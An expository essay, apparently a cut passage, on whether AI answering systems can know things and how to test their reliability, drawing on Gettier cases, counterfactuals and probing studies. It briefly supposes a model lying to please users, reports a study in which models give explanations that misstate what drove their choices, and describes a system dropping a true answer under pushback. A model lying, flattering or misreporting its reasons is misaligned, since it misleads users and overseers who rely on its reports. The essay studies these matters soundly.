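# Whether AI systems that answer questions can know, and how reliable they should be

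## What it means to ask whether an answering system knows

An answering system is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, with or without looking things up. People ask these systems about medicines, tax rules and many other subjects, and many of the answers are true. Whether such a system knows that its answers are true is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. How reliable it should be before people act on its answers is partly a question of measurement and partly one of how much harm a mistake could do.

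Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside it. The system answers that the two drugs interact and that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, which is true. Three questions are still open:

1. Does the system know that the drugs interact?
2. Can the patient come to know it from the system?
3. Is the system reliable enough for this use, which is deciding what pills to take?

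Whether an answering system knows things, whether people can learn from it, how reliable it is, and how reliable it should be are separate questions. A thermometer knows nothing in any ordinary sense, yet people learn the temperature from it. A system that answers 95 questions in 100 correctly may be reliable enough to settle a bet but not to check a prescription. People can also easily mistake a high test score, which is evidence of reliability, for proof that the system knows things.

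In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Duncan Pritchard (2026) argues that generative AI does not believe what it outputs, and that a user who simply trusts it gains no knowledge, because the answer could too easily have been false. He nonetheless accepts that the technology is generally reliable, meaning that it produces accurate results with high probability. A user who checks the answer against independent support can gain knowledge with the AI's help. A source can also be useful to a listener without believing what it says. Pritchard borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well without believing it, and he grants that her pupils can and should rely on what she teaches.

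### How a language model produces an answer

The part of an answering system that writes the text is a language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Over a vast amount of text, the parameters come to store a lot of information about the world, because that information helps the network predict the text. Later rounds of training reward answers that human raters or automatic checkers score highly. The parameters then stay fixed until the developers train the model again, so they don't reflect a change a shop made to its hours last week.

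To produce an answer, the network computes probabilities for the next token, the software usually draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If q is the question and t₁, …, tₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of that answer is

P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. One printed answer is therefore one draw. A model that puts 70 percent of its probability on "yes" and 30 percent on "no" will give the right answer to most people who ask and the wrong one to the rest, and none of them can see the split from the answer they got. Rewording the question changes q, and can change every factor with it.

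Many systems also search for documents and add the text of the pages they find to the model's input. The answer may then depend on those pages, on information already stored in the model's parameters, or on both, and a citation does not show which. But testers can do things with such a system that they cannot do with a human witness. They can ask it the same question five hundred times without it remembering the earlier rounds, or replace one page and keep everything else the same.

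### Knowledge as justified true belief

Knowledge here means knowledge of a proposition, a claim that is true or false, such as "these two drugs interact". Philosophers write p for the proposition and S for whoever might know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, in which S knows p exactly when p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p.

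Researchers have applied these three conditions to language models. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) separates them and tests the belief condition. In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) ask whether language models meet the definition and, if not, whether another form of knowledge suits them better.

Whether a claim is true does not depend on S, just as a coin that nobody looks at has still landed heads or tails. Belief here means being sure of something, or committed to it, which is more than thinking it likely. Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. In Colin Radford's 1966 example, Albert takes a history quiz and thinks he does not know the answers. He correctly answers 1603 when asked when Queen Elizabeth died, and he gets most of the other questions right too. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. His critics reply either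 that Albert believes it tacitly or that he does not know it. A language model that gives the correct date but adds that it is only guessing puts its user in much the same position as Albert's examiner.

The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of a student who guesses C on a multiple-choice test and may end up with a true belief, but still does not know the answer. Philosophers dispute what counts as justification. On one view, a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. On another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) surveys, a belief is justified if it came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) offers a case that would fail on either view: a system outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access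 to any tracking data. The paper denies that language models have beliefs but still classes this output as an unjustified assertion, arguing that one can assess the support for an output without assuming a mind behind it.

Having good evidence is also different from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores plenty of good evidence that a neighborhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. The same thing can happen in an answering system that uses retrieval. The model may have the right page in its input but base its answer on something else, and the link below the answer would look the same either way.

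Some philosophers also accept a looser sense of "know" that requires only true belief. In this sense, a teacher who asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just count those who write "Vienna". Much everyday talk about what chatbots know seems to use the word this way. That is harmless for questions about capitals, but less so for questions about drug interactions, where the person asking also cares whether the next answer will be right.

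### Gettier's objection

A belief can be true and justified and still be right by accident. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell mentions a stopped clock, which he calls the stock example. In the version on Cambridge University Press's blog (2018), a passer-by sees a wall clock reading 9:12 and believes that it is 9:12. The belief is true, but the clock had stopped at an earlier 9:12. Russell used the case to show that true belief is not enough for knowledge. Looking at a clock is normally a good way to tell the time, so the passer-by also seems justified, and the case therefore counts against defining knowledge as justified true belief too.

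Edmund Gettier (1963) made that objection explicit in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because he has never counted the coins that make it true.

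In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rental car, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Such examples are much older than Gettier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot and finds water there under a rock.

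An answering system can be in the same position as the passer-by. Suppose someone asks whether a certain pharmacy opens on Sundays. The system retrieves the pharmacy's own page, which is three years old and lists Sunday hours. Since then, the pharmacy has stopped opening on Sundays and, last month, started again, without updating the page. The system answers that the pharmacy is open on Sundays. This answer comes from a respectable source, and it would pass an accuracy test this month because it is true. Two months ago, the same page would have led to the same answer, which would have been false.

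*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that the design of AI agents, which act as well as answer questions, creates a Gettier problem. Common agent frameworks, it argues, lose the distinction between what a system observed and what it generated, so a claim can be treated as knowledge even when its justification has no connection to the fact that would make it true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the same idea to AI that takes correct actions but explains them incorrectly. The comparison is weaker in this case because Smith's reasons, in Gettier's example, did lead him to his belief, whereas an AI's wrong explanation may misdescribe what produced its action, and the action could still have a sound basis.

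The obvious repair is to require that the belief not rest on anything false. The passer-by assumes that the clock is running, and the answer about the pharmacy depends on the assumption that the page is current. A handout from the University of Edinburgh (2024) explains that this repair is difficult because many things people plausibly do know also have false presuppositions, and it is hard to define "presupposition" in a way that excludes the clock case and keeps the rest. In a variant from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith is having coffee with Brown in Barcelona. Smith still falsely believes that Jones owns a Ford, but he can see Brown, so he does know that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Likewise, an answer that draws on one outdated page and one current page may have all the support it needs from the current one.

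The repair also admits some cases that it should exclude. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is actually a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is hiding a few feet away. James's belief that there is a dog in the field comes directly from looking, not from inference from a falsehood, yet it is true only by luck.

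Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that adding more conditions of this kind would fail in the same way. If a false belief could also satisfy the added condition, one can start with a justified false belief that satisfies it, then change the story so that the belief turns out true by luck. The pharmacy example follows this method, since a good source is wrong and then the world changes to match it. Requiring justification that guarantees truth would block such examples, but ordinary evidence about the world never guarantees truth, so people would then know almost nothing about the world. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, but the proposed conditions are still useful for judging an answering system. Each one identifies a way a true answer can be defective, and a tester can look for that defect without first deciding whether the conditions add up to a definition.

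### Counterfactuals and nearby possible worlds

The problem with the stopped clock is that the passer-by would still have believed it was 9:12 if it had been 9:20. This is a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what would be the case if something else were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts it with the ordinary "if". "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true because somebody killed Kennedy, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false.

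The most popular account among philosophers, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, explains such sentences through possible worlds. A possible world is a way that the world could have been, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* puts it, and for Lewis one world is nearer to the actual world than another if it is more similar to it. His best-known example, which the course handout *Counterfactuals* (2025) discusses, is that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. To test the claim, one considers worlds where kangaroos lack tails and everything else is as much like the actual world as that allows, and asks whether the animals topple over there. With A > C for "if A were the case, C would be the case", and assuming that there are closest worlds to consider, the rule is:

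A > C is true if and only if C is true in all the closest worlds in which A is true.

Remote possibilities do not affect whether a counterfactual is true. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true even though the match would not have lit in a room without oxygen, because the actual room has oxygen and still has it in the nearest possible worlds where I strike the match.

It is often unclear which facts to hold fixed when imagining a different situation. In Quine's example, Caesar is in command during the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if one holds his brutality fixed, or catapults if one holds his weapons fixed. The same problem arises in asking whether the system would have answered differently if the pharmacy were closed on Sundays. It would have if one imagines a careful owner who corrects the page with every change. But the actual owner left the page alone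 through two changes of hours, so the nearest world in which the pharmacy is closed on Sundays is one where it never resumed Sunday opening and the old page is still up. In that world, the system still answers that the pharmacy is open. Testers who state what they are holding fixed, such as the pages and the date, avoid much of this dispute.

Several proposed conditions on knowledge take this form. For example, Robert Nozick's sensitivity and adherence conditions together require belief to vary with the fact, while the rival safety condition requires that S could not easily have held the belief and been wrong.

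A single correct answer shows only what the model said on one draw, given the actual facts. A system that would have given the same answer whatever the facts were could also have produced it, so the answer alone cannot establish that the system knows. The patient who reads it gains a true belief about warfarin, but whether that belief is knowledge depends on how easily reading the system's answer could have misled the patient and on what other support the patient has. We also can't estimate an error rate from one correct answer, so we have no rate to weigh against the harm of a mistake.

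Some tests measure how often a system's answers are right and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Others go further and check whether the system has beliefs at all, whether its true beliefs persist through new information and challenges, whether they track the facts, and whether its answers respond to evidence but not to mere pressure. Even with these results, people must still decide whether reliability without reasons is enough and how much reliability a given use requires.

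## Deciding whether the system has beliefs

Most definitions of knowledge require belief. Under those definitions, if a system has no beliefs, it does not know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, however often it answers correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, partly because they disagree about what a belief is. Some hold that only a being with a mind can believe anything. Others count as a belief any internal state that represents the world and guides behavior in the right way, and still others look only at behavior.

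### Paul's instrumental knowledge

The philosopher L.A. Paul defends a kind of knowledge that demands much less than ordinary belief does. In the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, she set out an account of "instrumental knowledge", which has three steps:

1. A belief is a state that guides the successful use of an instrument.
2. For a language model, the instrument is next-word generation, so its beliefs are the states that guide it to successful next words.
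3. Such a belief is justified if it reliably leads to success in a given context.

When someone asks about warfarin and ibuprofen, the model enters a state that makes words like "interact" and "bleeding" probable. If that state reliably produces suitable words in conversations about medicines, it is a justified belief in Paul's sense, even if nothing in the model represents drugs or blood. People have something similar when they use a microwave oven well without knowing how it heats food.

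What instrumental knowledge amounts to depends on what counts as success. If a user asks for a scene in a novel where a careless doctor tells a patient that the two drugs are safe together, a good continuation will contain a false statement about the drugs, but the states that produced it will have guided the instrument well. Instrumental knowledge therefore seems closer to knowing how to do something than to knowing that the drugs interact. If only true answers to factual questions counted as successes, justification would come close to process reliability, which is the share of beliefs formed in a given way that are true.

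Paul proposed instrumental knowledge in an earlier paper with Ilker Yildirim, which left open whether language models also have "worldly" knowledge like that of humans. Goddu, Noë and Thompson objected in *LLMs don't know anything* that the proposal treats language models as agents rather than as models. A weather model represents storms, but we'd normally say that the forecaster who uses it knows a storm is coming, not that the model does. If language models are like weather models, it is people, rather than the models, who use next-word generation as an instrument.

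Paul (2026) assumes that such models have no world model (an internal representation of how things are and how they affect each other) and do not understand language. The first assumption is doubtful. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. The model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that reads information from a model's internal states, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. When they edited the internal state so that a square changed color, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model also did equally well on games that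 began with an opening move left out of its training.

Othello is an easy case, because its rules work like a grammar that allows some sequences of moves and forbids others. But researchers have found that Llama 2, a general-purpose model, arranges places and historical events internally in a way that closely matches real geography and chronology. However, Vafa and colleagues found that systems that do well on the usual tests can differ in how coherent their internal models of a task are. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) gives a general reason to expect world models. It argues that a powerful enough learner exposed to language will learn a compressed model of the world, because language contains abstractions that people have developed over generations.

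So Paul's premise is too strong as a claim about all language models, though the evidence doesn't show that any of them has a complete or consistent world model. Her account could still hold without the premise, since a system that represents the world can also have instrumental knowledge. But there would then be less reason to credit the system with only instrumental knowledge, because it might have ordinary beliefs.

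### The case for ordinary beliefs

Ordinary beliefs come with desires and intentions, and people use all three to explain what someone does. To address whether language models have them, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They find strong evidence that the system has representations. They consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for an internal state to count as a representation: it carries information about the world, helps cause the system's behavior, takes part in recognizable reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it represents, or results from some kind of selection. The Othello model's board states meet the first two. As evidence of structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, trained only on text, was given examples that matched shades of red to numerical color codes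 and could then match blues. Training is a form of selection because it keeps the parameter settings that reduce the model's errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help an organism.

A system can represent something without believing it, just as a person can picture rain without thinking that it is raining. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behavior. According to representationalism, a belief that p is an internal state that represents p and plays the right role in producing behavior. On both views, a system with beliefs must behave fairly stably, but language models sometimes behave very differently after a small change in wording. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs, and they suggest two replies.

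A system whose answers vary between conversations might still have beliefs. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and be lying when its answers vary. Neither possibility would help an assessor much. If each conversation has its own agent, an assessor who finds a belief in testing learns little about the agent that a patient will talk to tomorrow. If the model is lying, its answers are poor evidence of what it believes.

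Grace Helton argues that nobody can believe something they are unable to give up when faced with strong counterevidence. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so her view seems to rule out belief in these models. But models adjust their answers to information in the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore suggest that the temporary states a model enters while processing a prompt could be beliefs, even if the information in its fixed parameters could not. In the pharmacy example, the system would have no standing belief about the Sunday hours, but it might form one while it processes the retrieved page.

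They conclude that language models do represent the world, but that the evidence on beliefs and desires is inconclusive.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the question more testable by looking for an internal representation that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and that the model uses to produce its output. Offering people bets on a claim is a standard way to find out what they believe, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect and edit every part of its internal state. The table gives an example of passing and an example of failing each of the paper's four criteria.

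| Criterion | What it requires | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marking is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned | "Paris is the capital of France" is marked true and "Penguins can fly" false | Settled facts are marked correctly no more often than by chance |
| Coherence | The markings are consistent with each other and survive rewording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same marking | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are both marked true |
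| Uniformity | The same marking works across subjects | One method reads the marking for both cities and numbers | The method works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on the marking to produce its output | After researchers switch "umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain | The switch makes no difference to the advice |

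The more fully a marking meets the criteria, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The criteria work best together. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, used probes to find what looked like an accurate marking, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had evidently picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Even a better set of sentences may not separate "true" from "true and easy to verify online", because researchers can only test accuracy on facts that are already settled.

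Coherence can be tested without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a system should not be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Coherence alone is not enough, because an internal marking could be fairly coherent while tracking what most Westerners believe instead of what is true. On uniformity, Marks and Tegmark found that the internal marking of truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against a single representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark also tested use, by editing the marking and checking whether the model's true-or-false judgments changed. But such judgments are only one of many things a model could use a belief for, and there is no comprehensive test for the others.

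Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can have reasonable beliefs that are false, but they still prefer accuracy to reasonableness as a criterion because it is much easier to test and because true beliefs would explain why the models perform so well. They do not claim that any model meets all four criteria. If none does, they think it would not be very helpful to say that the models have beliefs.

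### Arguments against belief

Krzanowski and Lipińska think that this search rests on a category mistake, the error of applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing. They define belief as the mental stance of taking a proposition to be true. They argue that machines have no mental states and so cannot believe anything unless we redefine the word. They reject the four criteria because the criteria concern how a model functions internally, not the rational grounds that justification requires. They prefer a new term, "knowledgeS", for the structured language that the models produce from statistical patterns in human writing. They allow that someone could redefine truth, belief and justification to suit AI systems, but they doubt this would solve any problem.

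The best reply is that their argument assumes its conclusion. Whether a language model has mental states is the point in dispute, and on an interpretationist or representationalist view it could have beliefs if it behaved or functioned in the right way. The argument also can't rest on developers training the models to predict text. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth on some subjects because doing so helped them reproduce. Redefining belief would also have a practical use, because if researchers could find a belief inside a model, they could check whether its answers were honest even on subjects where nobody knows the truth. Still, Krzanowski and Lipińska have a point about ordinary usage. When people say that a doctor believes a drug is safe, they usually assume that she can give her grounds and answer for them,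 and a system could meet all four criteria without being able to do either.

Another argument is that the outputs of language models are meaningless because the models have no contact with the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller (2020) imagine a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate one of the islanders. Then an islander invents a catapult and describes it. According to the argument, the octopus cannot understand this message because it has never seen anything like a catapult.

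Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a representation does not need direct contact with its object. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but suggest that a clever enough one could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. The objection applies less well to models that process images as well as text.

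Whether the outputs have meaning is a separate question from whether the system has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically without knowing French. The speaker has beliefs, whether or not the sentences mean anything when they say them. A printed drug leaflet, on the other hand, has meaning but no beliefs. A patient can understand the sentence "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin" whether or not the system that produced it has beliefs.

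The logician Jan Broersen objects that there is a gap between knowledge and behavior. Two systems can print the same correct sentence for different reasons. An interpretationist could answer that a broad and stable enough pattern of behavior leaves no gap, because having a belief just is showing such a pattern. For practical purposes, it is better to accept the gap and try to narrow it with other evidence. Researchers can edit a model's internal states, as in the Othello experiment, or compare the reasons a model gives with the factors that predict its choices.

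### Two experiments from 2026

Freedman and Toni (2026) made a comparison of this second kind in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave language models pairs of options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other problems were about public policy and software. Neither option in a pair was better on every attribute. The model chose one and named the attribute that mattered most. They tested four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without extended reasoning.

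For each model, setting and subject, they used 400 problems to fit a formula for the probability of choosing option A:

log[P(A) / (1 − P(A))] = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each β is the weight that attribute seems to have in the model's choices. Multiplying β by d shows how far the attribute moves the choice toward A or B. The attribute that moves it most toward the predicted choice is the apparent reason for that choice.

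On 100 new problems for each subject, the formula predicted the models' choices 80.4 percent of the time, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute the models named matched the apparent reason in only 61.0 percent of cases. The named attribute disagreed with the formula in 42.0 percent of cases where the top two attributes were nearly tied, and in 11.0 percent of cases where one clearly stood out. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named that attribute.

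The researchers also looked at 314 cases where the formula's reason for the choice differed from the model's. Removing the information about the attribute the formula picked out changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute the model named. The formula was therefore often a better guide to the choice than the model's own explanation.

Freedman and Toni call what they found a weak form of "superficial belief", after the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behavior. That seems fair for priorities, but the study is weaker evidence about factual beliefs. The prompt supplied all the facts, and giving safety more weight than durability is different from believing that a certain drug is safe. The tasks were also artificial, and the models were smaller than the leading systems. The more useful result for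 an assessor is that a system's explanation of an answer may be wrong even when its answers follow a clear pattern.

The other experiment, in *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), used Moore's paradox to test whether language models understand what an assertion requires of a speaker. The paradox, named after the philosopher G.E. Moore, is that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, because it often rains without people knowing, yet it is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The experiment is relevant to the other half of Paul's premise, that the models do not understand language.

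The study tested 12 models, eleven with open weights and Claude Haiku 5.5, on sentences built from 200 propositions. A speaker called Robin says something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and the model judges whether this makes sense. Overall, the models rated such sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. When Robin was instead reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding her own comment, the models accepted the same words far more often, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points. So the models' judgments depended on what Robin was doing with the words as well as on the words themselves.

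The researchers then checked whether the models reached these judgments by reasoning about the speaker. They asked each model what Robin would be likely to say in each of 12 situations. Separately, they asked which situation she was likely to be in, given what she had said. If a model reasons consistently, its answers should fit the rule

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s),

where S(u | s) is the probability that Robin says u in situation s, P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and L(s | u) is how likely it is once she has spoken. If Robin would never say something in a certain situation, then hearing her say it should rule that situation out.

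Most of the models broke this rule. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but believes that it is false. Most of the models predicted that she would not say the paradoxical sentence in that situation, but as listeners they thought she might well be in it when she did say the sentence. Such errors became more common when the models reasoned before answering, occurring in 27 to 58 percent of the situations where they were possible, depending on the model family. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

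The evidence for this includes the models' written reasoning, which for Haiku and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89 percent of cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because a philosophy student who understood the paradox would probably mention Moore too. The inconsistency between the two sets of answers is stronger evidence. The results count against the claim that language models understand nothing about language, but they also show that a correct judgment can come from a learned rule. They do not show whether the models believe anything.

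An answering system can easily produce something like Moore's sentence about itself. It may state that the two drugs interact and, when the user asks, add that as an AI it has no beliefs. If the disclaimer is true, the answer is more like Robin reading from her worksheet than a sincere assertion. But the disclaimer is weak evidence that the system lacks beliefs, because training shapes what a model outputs about itself along with its other outputs.

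### What an assessor may assume

Experts were already divided in 2024, when Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. They asked about five definitions of knowledge:

- **True belief:** S believes p, p is true, and the belief fits with S's other beliefs.
- **Justified true belief:** the traditional analysis, which does not require the belief to fit with S's other beliefs.
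- **Knowledge as basic:** knowledge can't be broken down into belief and other parts. For a language model, this would mean that p is in its store of knowledge.
- **Intellectual virtue:** S reaches the true belief by aiming at the truth.
- **Prediction:** S's belief leads to correct predictions about relevant matters.

The same answers can count as knowledge under one definition but not another. Meta's Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals and gave a sound explanation. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. According to the researchers, the model knows that platypuses are mammals if knowledge is justified true belief, but not if knowledge is true belief that fits with everything else the model believes. It also counts as knowing this by the prediction standard, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right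 most of the time.

Among the philosophers, 54 percent said that language models did not know anything at the time, and 11 percent said that they did. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes. More people in both groups, 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists, said that language models could know things in theory. The answers about models at the time are now out of date, but the underlying disagreement remains. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the current disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which better test scores alone are unlikely to resolve.

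An assessor can evaluate a system without first settling whether it has beliefs. The assessor can reasonably assume that a language model has internal states that carry information about the world and affect its output, because researchers have found such states and changed the output by editing them. But the assessor cannot safely assume that a given answer expresses a belief, or that the reasons a system gives for an answer are the ones that produced it.

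For practical purposes, an assessor can treat a system as believing p if it answers that p is true, does so when the question is reworded, and relies on p when answering related questions. For example, a system that counts as believing that warfarin and ibuprofen interact should not recommend ibuprofen when a user on warfarin asks what to take for a headache. This working definition leaves open whether the system has a mind. If the system turns out to have no beliefs, it does not know, in the traditional sense, that the drugs interact, but the test results still describe how it answers. The user might still learn about the interaction from it, as the creationist teacher's pupils learn from her.

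## Testing whether a true belief is stable

Suppose the system tells the patient on warfarin that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, and the patient types "Are you sure?" If the system then says the combination is fine, its first answer was true but did the patient little good. On one old view, knowledge is true belief that lasts, so such a system lacks knowledge.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to the town of Larissa with one who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. Both lead people there successfully, so Meno wonders why anyone prizes knowledge above right opinion, a question philosophers call the Meno problem.

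Socrates replies with the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works could supposedly move. The statues are worth a great deal if tied down but little otherwise, because they run away. True opinions also do good for as long as they stay, but they tend to escape until their owner ties them down by working out why they are true. W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation calls this "causal reasoning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* applies the idea to the road to Larissa, which may at first seem to go the wrong way. A guide who merely has the right opinion might then lose confidence in it.

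Plato does not give a convincing reason why known beliefs last longer. As Olsson (2011) points out in a survey also titled *The Value of Knowledge*, Plato relied on his theory that learning is remembering (the theory of recollection), which few people now accept.

Timothy Williamson has a more modern explanation. In a passage from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), which Logins quotes in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (2021), a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, though he risks discovery by staying so long. Williamson thinks that "he knew there was a diamond in the house" explains this better than "he believed truly that there was". A burglar with a merely true belief might have heard that the diamond was under the bed when it was actually in a drawer. After looking under the bed, he would probably decide that there was no diamond and leave. If he knew that there was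 a diamond, his belief did not depend on a false premise like this, so he is more likely to go on looking:

P(searches all night | knew at the start) > P(searches all night | believed truly without knowing)

Gettier's Smith is in the same position as the misinformed burglar. If he heard that Jones had not got the job, he would drop his belief that the man who will get it has ten coins in his pocket, even though that belief is true. Williamson adds that a true belief can be fragile because there is misleading evidence all around. For example, a patient may give up a true belief after an evening on forums where people report taking both drugs without trouble. Knowledge can be lost too, and Williamson claims only that this is less likely.

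Many philosophers think that belief always explains what people do, so knowledge adds nothing to the explanation of what the burglar did. Logins defends Williamson by arguing that none of the proposed substitutes explains such cases better than knowledge does. In Williamson's other example, a visitor knocks on your door and gets no reply. He will probably take offence if he knew you were in, but if he only believed it, he is more likely to conclude that he was wrong.

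### Why stability is not all that makes knowledge valuable

Edward Craig objected in 1990 that many true beliefs don't need to last. Someone who wants to know the time needs a true belief now, and may not care about remembering it tomorrow. But people in that situation still seem to want knowledge rather than a lucky guess. Stability also adds little where evidence against the belief is unlikely to turn up.

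A defender of the stability view can reply that people seldom know in advance whether they will need a belief again or meet evidence against it, so they have some reason to prefer a belief that would survive. But this reason is fairly weak, because knowledge often takes more work to get than a true belief. The reason also hardly accounts for how widely people prefer knowledge. Stability probably explains only part of the value of knowledge.

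Other answers to the Meno problem involve other people or later occasions. Olsson finds one in Kant, for whom knowledge rests on grounds that are valid for everyone, so the person who has it can pass it on. David Armstrong gave another in 1973, when he wrote that a man with a merely true belief was right this time but is likely to be wrong when the same sort of situation comes up again.

Linda Zagzebski has a well-known objection to answers that appeal to reliability, as Armstrong's does. She argues that a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable source, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good coffee. The objection has some force if only the cup already made matters, but someone choosing a machine also cares about tomorrow's coffee. The stability view avoids the objection in a similar way, since someone who holds a true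 belief today may not still hold it tomorrow.

For someone assessing an answering system, stability is more useful as a sign of knowledge than as a definition of it. A patient asking about tonight's headache may not care whether the system would give the same answer next week. But if a passing remark can make the system abandon a true answer, it probably had little support for that answer.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

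The text a language model has to work with, such as earlier messages, retrieved pages and the user's doubts, can change, though the model doesn't forget as time passes. A test of stability therefore has to specify which additions to that text should leave a belief unchanged. Some additions should change it, and a system that learns that a pharmacy has closed down should stop believing that it opens on Sundays.

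Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, which he set out in papers from 2013 to 2015, gives an exact answer for rational believers. It is a theory of belief rather than knowledge, so a stable belief in his sense can be false. It builds on a simpler idea called the Lockean thesis, which says that S believes p when the probability S gives to p is above some threshold t. Leitgeb requires the probability to stay above the threshold in a range of circumstances:

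If S believes p, then P(p | x) > t for every x that S does not disbelieve.

P(p | x) is the probability of p given that x is true. It equals the probability that p and x are both true, divided by the probability of x. To disbelieve x is to believe that x is false. So p must remain probable enough given any claim that S believes or is undecided about, but it need not remain so given a claim that S disbelieves. Without that exception, nobody could believe anything, because the probability of p given that p is false is zero.

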